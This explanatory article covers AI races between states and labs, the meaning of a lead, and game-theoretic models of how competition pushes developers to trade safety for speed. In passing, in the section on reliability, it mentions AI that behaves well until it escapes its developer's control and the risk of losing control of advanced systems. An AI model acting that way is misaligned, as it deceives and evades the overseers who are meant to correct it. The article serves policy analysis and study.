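# AI races and why an actor in the lead may refuse to give up capability

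## What counts as an AI race, a lead and giving up capability

An AI race is a competition in which states or companies gain from reaching a capability in artificial intelligence (AI) before others do. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China, and to their companies that build the most capable systems. Those systems, including unreleased ones, form the frontier. The actor furthest ahead is the leader, and the others are followers.

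Much of the debate concerns systems that do not exist yet, or whose existence is disputed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that. People who expect either soon may think that whoever builds it first will win the race permanently, while those who doubt that it is coming soon may still want to be first for commercial or military reasons.

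### The competitors and what they stand to gain

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Chinese developers mentioned most often are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All of them are companies, and much of what they want from being first is commercial. *AI and Arms Races*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable metrics of success. Funding differs greatly between the two countries. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu raised roughly $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing combined, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It is less certain how long a first mover can keep earning more than its rivals. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), points to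 the view that users treat AI models as interchangeable and switch between them based on cost and convenience.

Governments hope AI will bring them influence and military power as well as revenue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of how far the idea has spread. According to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Its influence would come from technical standards and from other countries' dependence on its chips and software. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has told the armed forces that "speed wins". Some analysts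 go much further and fear that advanced AI could make a nuclear deterrent useless, either by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by enabling missile defences that stop every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

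China's published aims look different. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, in a document that did much to start American talk of a race. But the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer reported. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". Chinese developers also gain influence by giving models away. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that Chinese open models bring goodwill and ecosystem advantages when projects around the world build on them.

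### A lead and a decisive strategic advantage

A lead is the gap in capability between the most advanced actor and the next. Observers often state it in months. If a follower can do today what the leader could do six months ago, the lead is six months. In a letter from late 2025, Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, judged that China was behind the United States but "not by years". Sam Roggeveen quoted the letter in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*.

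Any such figure is uncertain. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, and outsiders cannot see what a company has built but not released. A country can also lead in models but trail in electricity supply or in how widely its firms and army use AI. CEPA's analysts say there are so many statistics that people can pick ones that support whatever story they want.

A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger lead, great enough for one actor to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and to keep that position. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the test is the ability to achieve "complete world domination". The requirement to keep the position excludes most historical cases. For example, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it could not keep its monopoly.

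The usual argument that a lead could become decisive starts with the automation of work. AI that can do most labour, including scientific research, would speed up economic and technological growth, and the leader would turn the resulting wealth and technology into military superiority. If AI also speeds up AI research, each generation of systems helps to build the next, and a small lead could widen very fast (an "intelligence explosion"). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions what seems to be an unstated premise of the case for racing, that at some level of capability the leader dominates everyone one level below. Perhaps no level gives that advantage, and a leader at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first would then be worth little unless the leader were also far ahead.

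### From pausing to relinquishing

An actor that holds a powerful capability can restrain itself in several ways, and the costs of these are very unequal.

Pausing means stopping work to advance a capability for a time while keeping what one has built. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A laboratory that agreed would have kept its existing models, staff and customers. The delay would have been a serious loss only if its rivals carried on.

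Withholding a system means keeping it from the public or from rivals while retaining the ability to use it. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for most of the year because it feared misuse. Withholding can also be partial. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Customers could use the model, but OpenAI disclosed little about its methods. Competitors nonetheless learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this sequence to show how hard it is to keep AI secrets.

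An actor that shares a capability gives up exclusive possession of it but can still use it. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models for others to build on, and DeepSeek built some of its own models on them.

To relinquish a capability is to give it up, by destroying it or placing it under others' control, so that it cannot quickly be recovered. Clear examples are scarce, and the nearest is perhaps Facebook's face recognition. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting innovation in face recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. In 2021 his company switched off Facebook's face-recognition system and said it would delete the stored face templates of more than a billion people. The company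 did not fully relinquish the capability, because it kept its engineers and their knowledge, and in 2024 it began using face recognition again, against fraudulent advertisements. To relinquish a frontier model, a developer would have to delete the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and anything that would let it train the same model again, or hand all of this to somebody else.

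These acts can be ranked only roughly by how much the actor gives up. Meta shared Llama while racing hard, and a military that withholds everything it has may not consider this a sacrifice, because it keeps sole use of the system. Relinquishing a system is different because the holder can no longer use it, and so loses any protection it gave against a rival who secretly keeps a copy. A government can therefore consistently favour a pause and refuse to hand its models to an international body.

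### Why rivals may race when both would prefer restraint

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the problem concisely. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than another pair of choices would.

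Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, use that game to set out their opponents' reasoning. Two actors, A and B, each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, and only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

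The conclusion depends on how the outcomes are ranked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race raises the danger of war and of losing control of AI, and they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, since holding back would yield 0. Larger changes to the payoffs would alter the conclusion. If a race would probably end in catastrophe for everyone, racing together could be worse than losing, and the best reply to a racing rival would be to stay out. Or suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, because even a lone racer may lose control of what it builds. If the payoff for a joint race is 1, there are then two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back. An actor confident that the other would hold back would have no reason to race, so the problem would be trust. Much of the disagreement about AI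 policy is about which of these payoff tables is closest to the truth. Real rivals also choose repeatedly and can influence each other's later choices.

Each side in the table likes winning best, but a security dilemma can arise even between states that have no wish to win anything. The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978 as the situation in which the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. The others respond, and the first state may end up no safer than before, or less safe. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, applies the idea to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In one of his historical cases, fear of French work on poison gas helped spur Germany's own in the First World War, and the result was more suffering on both sides with no great military advantage to either. He sees a similar danger if one military hands decisions to machines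 to gain speed and its rivals feel they must do the same. But Scharre also cites Charles Glaser, another theorist of the dilemma, who holds that a state is sometimes better off arming even though its competitors will arm in response.

### The dispute over "race" and "arms race"

Scharre mainly argues in that article that military competition in AI is real but is not an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as simultaneous and abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by the rivalry itself. On this account, spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year, while in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent and can reach 25. An outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre gave the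 share as roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" over which military can put the technology to use.

Other figures look more like a build-up. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, which works out to about 31 percent a year. But Wallace's thresholds apply to military spending as a whole, and a small item can grow quickly without changing the total much.

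Scharre's other objection, which would hold even if the sums were larger, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that private firms do most of the investing, chiefly in things that are not weapons. He accepts that nations may be in a *technology* race to adopt AI, with large stakes. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, after Europe had industrialised. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the American defence think tank CNAS, also compares AI to electricity but concludes that there will be many AI arms races, with a blurry line between civilian and military uses.

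Another objection to the word "race" concerns its effects. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warned of incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and of a greater risk of conflict. They granted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts, such as competition for a small pool of researchers, but looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, draws on their work and adds that people in a race come to see ethical considerations as impediments and remove them.

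Ó hÉigeartaigh has since examined whether the story is true. He and Loke argued in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, because most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and there were no signs of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The article in Transformer, whose author worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a longer study, examines who tells the story in Washington and what they want. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project, while asking for billions in government funding. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

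People's motives for making a claim do not settle whether it is true, and published plans would not reveal a secret programme. Better evidence that the Chinese state is not racing is that it has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort would need. This evidence does not extend to companies, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all voiced ambitions to build AGI. Rendall and his co-authors, writing in October 2026, say only that China does not *yet* appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

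Arbel and Tokson reject the race metaphor. They argue that AI development has no finish line, so a lead brings only temporary rewards unless the winner uses it to permanently disable its competitor. They also think that calling AI development a race can start one, because each side treats the other's investment as proof that the race is real. By June 2026, the Bennett School of Public Policy had published an anthology of such doubts, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

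Similar objections have come from the Chinese side. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. In September 2026 *Beijing Review*, a state-run magazine, published Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a signed opinion piece, not a government statement. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real but argues that American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then strengthen the American case for restrictions. If each side expects the other to exploit any restraint, he argues, acceleration looks rational to both.

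There is still a case for keeping the word "race". Roggeveen, writing for the Lowy Institute, observes that the race for the atomic bomb mattered a great deal in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had been first. It is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. He thinks the choice of word depends on whether AI will be a weapon greater than nuclear weapons, and on whether the present is more like the Second World War or the Cold War. A decisive strategic advantage, if one is attainable, would also supply the missing finish line. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) keeps the term "AI race" and divides it into a military arms race and a corporate race, so whether there is a race doesn't depend entirely on Beijing's intentions. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but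 one among American companies, all of which a single government could bind by law.

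## How competition makes developers trade safety for speed

In the prisoner's dilemma, an actor can only race or hold back. Developers usually settle somewhere in between when they decide how long to test a system before using it, or how many of their chips to use for safety research. Economists and political scientists have modeled these decisions, and several of their models build on the one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

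### A race between two teams

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Every precaution therefore slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

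In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 0, teams do not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which would mean an enmity above 1.

Suppose that two teams, A and B, know each other's capability. A has 0.9, B has 0.7, and their enmity is 0.5. Call A's safety level s. If B lets A win, B can expect 0.5 × s, because A succeeds with probability s and B values that success at 0.5. To win instead, B must make up for starting 0.2 behind. Its own safety level has to be below s − 0.2, and this is also the most it can expect from winning. B therefore has no reason to undercut A as long as

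s − 0.2 ≤ 0.5 × s, which means s ≤ 0.4.

A wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. It wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If A had chosen 0.6, B could have expected a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from undercutting A. In equilibrium B chooses a safety level of 0.2, which makes its score equal to A's, so A would lose if it were any safer.

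With other numbers, the same steps show that the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap were 0.5, A could be completely safe. If there were no gap, neither team would take any precautions. A takes risks because B is so close, even though B never builds anything in this equilibrium.

### Enmity, numbers and information

More enmity makes the race more dangerous because the more a team minds losing, the more risk it will accept to win. If the enmity between A and B were 1, A's safety level would be 0.2 and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

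To study the other influences, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range and average over the possible races. They compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows them all. When capability ranges from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

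| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams raise the danger in every column. When all capabilities are public, the danger rises because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. When no team knows any capabilities, each of five teams expects to win only one time in five. Cutting precautions makes a team's own AI more dangerous, but the team suffers from this only if it wins. Cutting them also improves its odds as much as it would with two teams, so each team has more reason to do it.

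Information can only reduce safety here, because two teams that know nothing about their capabilities already choose complete safety. On average, they would lose more than they gained by cutting precautions. Once they learn each other's capability, they cut precautions if they are close and stay completely safe if they are far apart.

There are exceptions to both results. When the range of capability is narrow, winning depends much more on cutting precautions than on skill. If capability runs only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.2, two teams that know only their own capability cause a disaster 72 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent if they also know each other's. Extra teams can reduce the danger when the range is wide and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If capability runs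 from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

### When knowing a rival's capability helps

The highest score always wins in that model, but *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also plays a part. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77 percent if it is 6, and 98 percent if it is 20.

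Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it gives up. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, as Armstrong and colleagues found for high enmity. Below 6, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk. Opening AI laboratories to a rival's inspectors would therefore help most while nobody is sure which research will work. It could backfire once two developers are close and both know what remains to be done.

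Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and American spending rose steeply. The United States went ahead with the first test in 1945, although project physicist Edward Teller had feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable, but some worry remained until after the test. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from greater certainty about the technology.

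The "missile gap" is an example of harmful secrecy. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would soon have hundreds. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief with boasts that he later admitted were a bluff. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles, compared with 40 of its own. Better information might have prevented some of the early rush, but the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

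Another result is that both states take fewer precautions when the loser of the race also runs risky tests. Each state's precautions then protect its rival as well as itself, and do less to determine whether its own victory will be safe. This assumption probably fits AI better than the original one, since several developers train and use dangerous systems before anybody has won.

### Waiting to learn

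In these models, each actor makes a single choice about safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets two states wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up in every round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits may reach the highest level, where the technology is completely safe, but its rival may deploy first.

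Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back, and if the follower catches up, they deploy only a weaker version. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Reducing the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each use safer but the whole race more dangerous, because the states would start taking a risk they had avoided. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They suggest that it could happen with fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have been reluctant to field for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A partial improvement might persuade them that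 the weapons were safe enough.

Safety research doesn't always backfire in this way. Once both states are already willing to deploy their most powerful technology, every safety improvement reduces the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Safety researchers could also focus on the weaker version of the technology, to encourage states to use it instead of the more powerful one.

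In the same model, close races are not always the most dangerous. A follower that is far behind may give up, but one with a fair chance of winning may gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. If enmity is high, such a race can become safer when the follower catches up, because the follower can then compete with a version of the technology it understands better.

Competition can also make developers too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments without taking the risk themselves. In their model, a race to the bottom arises when moving first brings a large advantage, and is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

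### Acting first when everyone would suffer

It seems natural that a sufficiently terrible disaster would deter everyone from causing it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails once a race is under way. In his model, the actor that deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability p the AGI is safe and worth V, and otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

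- for the leader, p × V − (1 − p) × D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − p) × D

The loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when an actor compares leading with following. Suppose p is 50 percent, I is 10 and D is 100. Leading is better than following whenever V is above 20, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only when V is above 120. Between those values, an actor deploys AGI even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region. If D were 1,000, the lower limit would still be 20, but the upper limit would rise to 1,020.

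Tan's argument depends on the assumption that if an actor waits, its rival deploys AGI with the same chance of failure, so waiting offers no protection. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the actor would avoid the catastrophe by waiting and would deploy only when V was above 120. If it thought the rival had an 80 percent chance of deploying, it would deploy when V was above 40. Tan contrasts his result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). In their model, two players choose whether to race, and mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with its makers') exceeds the advantage of being first. Both results can be right, and which one applies to AI depends on whether developers still have reason to think that a rival would hold back if they did.

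A developer has more reason to race if it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, then in the example above it does better by leading if AGI has any value at all. The worse it thinks a failure would be, the stronger its reason to get there first. Tan interprets public statements by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and by Elon Musk and Sam Altman this way. But if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is mistaken.

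### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Some firms may race even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens when the market is above a critical size. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

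In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the separate pressures on such firms. His main scenario has three equal labs and covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Several of its inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

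Gan asks how much safer one more month would have to make things before a lab would accept the delay. He measures this by the fall in the total hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. A racing lab requires a fall of about 8.3 percentage points, and three pressures make up that figure:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, because a lab values later profits less.
- Harm to others adds 0.50. Each lab counts only its own third of the losses it may cause, so it requires three times the benefit that the three labs would require together.
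- The contest for the prize adds 7.5, because a lab that arrives a month later is less likely to become the commercial leader.

Removing the pressures one at a time shows how they interact.

| Pressures on each lab | Benefit required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience, harm to others and contest | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Impatience and contest | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
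| Impatience and harm to others | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Impatience only | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The last row describes a common rule that maximises the labs' joint profit, under which the period would take 69 months. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs already take full account of the harm to others, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of that original gap. The two figures average 65 percent. If Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44 percent, and harm to others matters more than the contest.

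Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and the 7.5 points don't measure how much labs care about winning. He assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability, then made the contest strong enough to produce that result. The contest's estimated effect therefore covers everything that impatience and disregard for harm to others don't explain, including factors the model omits, such as government pressure or researchers' ambition. The qualitative result, that competition and disregard for harm are much stronger together than either is alone, is easier to trust. A lab that ignores most of the harm it may cause is more easily tempted by a prize.

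The scenario also shows how little one lab can achieve by itself. If one of the three slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others cut their spending on capability only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The chance of catastrophe would be 53 percent with two labs racing instead of three, and 81 percent with four.

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Gan considers what happens when labs share the discoveries themselves. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. In the model, this removes both the contest and the harm to others, and the labs slow down to the common pace. But a lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. Openness about who is ahead can also help. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and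 Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

### Reliability and the cost of safety

All these models assume that greater safety reduces speed or performance. President Eisenhower faced this trade-off when he let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons in a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order, which made the response faster and an accidental nuclear war more likely. In AI development, safety research uses chips that could otherwise go to capability research or customers. But safety can also help a developer compete where customers and operators demand reliability. A bank does not want software that invents figures, and an army does not want a weapon that fails in combat.

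*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that companies may have a profit motive to make AI safe if the market or fear of costly regulation demands it, but that fierce competition may distort this motive. The drug industry shows what makes such a motive strong. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug makers compete hard to reach the market but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators reject products without extensive tests, companies that cut corners face huge liability and damage to their reputations, and patients, doctors and insurers prefer drugs with a proven record. By contrast, most uses of AI have little or no approval process, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is.

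Demand for reliability works best against faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves. It does much less about a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, or one that behaves well until it escapes its developer's control. Even actors who bear all the harm of a failure may cut corners if they fear losing. Stafford and colleagues get similar results when a disaster harms only the state that deployed the technology. They mention the American military's rapid adoption of new aircraft during the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

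Requiring more safety work may also achieve less than expected. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent at every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower it to about 4 percent. Without that rule, labs respond by moving computing power from serving customers to capability research, which rises from 50 to 75 percent of the total.

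### The size of the prize and beliefs about risk

The models' results also depend heavily on the winner taking most of the prize. If a one-month head start affected the contest only half as much, Gan's labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. In Tan's example, giving the follower a quarter of the value of a safe AGI raises the threshold for deployment from 20 to 40. The leader would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both sides together only if the follower received about 45 percent. If users switch between AI models as easily as Arbel and Tokson suggest, commercial pressure is weaker than the models imply. A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage could still behave as the models predict.

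The assumption that actors know the risk is harder to defend. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In reality, AI developers disagree widely about this, and they may behave recklessly because they think the danger is small. Gan calculates that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest can explain why labs would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability. This is probably because labs are impatient and some of the harm falls on others, which would already make them go at least that fast. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Labs that shared this view would have little reason to slow down even if speed did not improve their chances of winning. Better evidence of danger might change their behaviour more than a smaller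 prize would.

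## Whether being ahead makes a developer more careful

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful. But each team chooses its precautions only once, and no team can catch up afterwards. Real developers can change speed at any time, so a leader that slows down has to consider whether its rivals will use the delay to catch up.

### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can move at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only when at least one firm is above the threshold. Both firms then face a hazard rate, the chance per year of a disaster given that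 none has happened yet, which can rise as the leading firm's capability moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

When firms pause above the threshold, the danger remains because they still have the systems they built. The pause only allows time for the threshold to rise to the level of those systems.

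Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, the follower races while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. During the pause, the leader keeps everything it has built but lets its lead shrink. It may stop at once, or never stop if the threshold is too far behind. When both firms are level with the threshold, they move at its speed.

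### When pacing pays

Suppose, for illustration, that firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year and that profits grow at 10 percent a year when both firms go at full speed. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of full speed and that the hazard is the same at every distance above it.

If both firms start on the threshold and pace along it, they face no danger and their profits grow at 5 percent a year. Each firm's future profits are then worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, the multiple is 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + hazard), or 1 / (0.05 + hazard). Pacing is worth more if the hazard is above 0.05, roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster each year.

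This comparison of two joint outcomes does not alone prove that either is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are also better off under mutual restraint, yet each gains by breaking it. Finding the equilibria requires knowing how each firm's progress separately affects a firm's profit. If a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 30 percent a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers it at a rate of 20 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's main result gives the last column of this table. That result covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold.

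| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is 0.05, which is the difference between full speed and the threshold's speed (0.5) multiplied by the net growth of profits (0.10). The upper cutoff is 0.15, because it uses the growth from a firm's own progress (0.30) instead of net growth.

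Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last. A firm that breaks away sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. Between the cutoffs, a firm does not gain by breaking away if its rival follows the pacing profile. The rival starts racing as soon as it falls behind, so the firm faces the danger of a race without getting a lasting lead. Above the upper cutoff, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by spending some time on the threshold even if its rival never slows down. The danger it avoids outweighs the part of the lead it loses.

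Between the cutoffs, a leader's best choice depends on what it expects from the follower. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader has a small lead and starts on the threshold. If it expects the follower to catch up and then pace, it does best to slow down. If it expects the follower to race forever, it does best to race, though racing is worth only about 1.5 percent more than slowing down (0.3448 times its current profit rate, compared with 0.3396).

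Firms can race in this model even when the danger is severe. A hazard of 0.04 a year, which is below the lower cutoff, means a 55 percent chance of disaster over 20 years. The firms accept this risk because they discount the future and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

The effect of safety research depends on what it changes. If it makes the threshold rise at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and pacing becomes possible at lower hazards. But if it reduces the hazard above the threshold from 0.06 to 0.04, firms that could have paced now only race. This resembles the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found.

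### The size of the lead

A longer lead can make the leader less willing to slow down. Take the same example with a hazard of 0.10 and a leader that is on the threshold. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the follower gains half a unit on it each year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply the following values, as multiples of the leader's current annual profit:

| Lead, in years of full-speed work | Value of slowing down | Value of racing forever |
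|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

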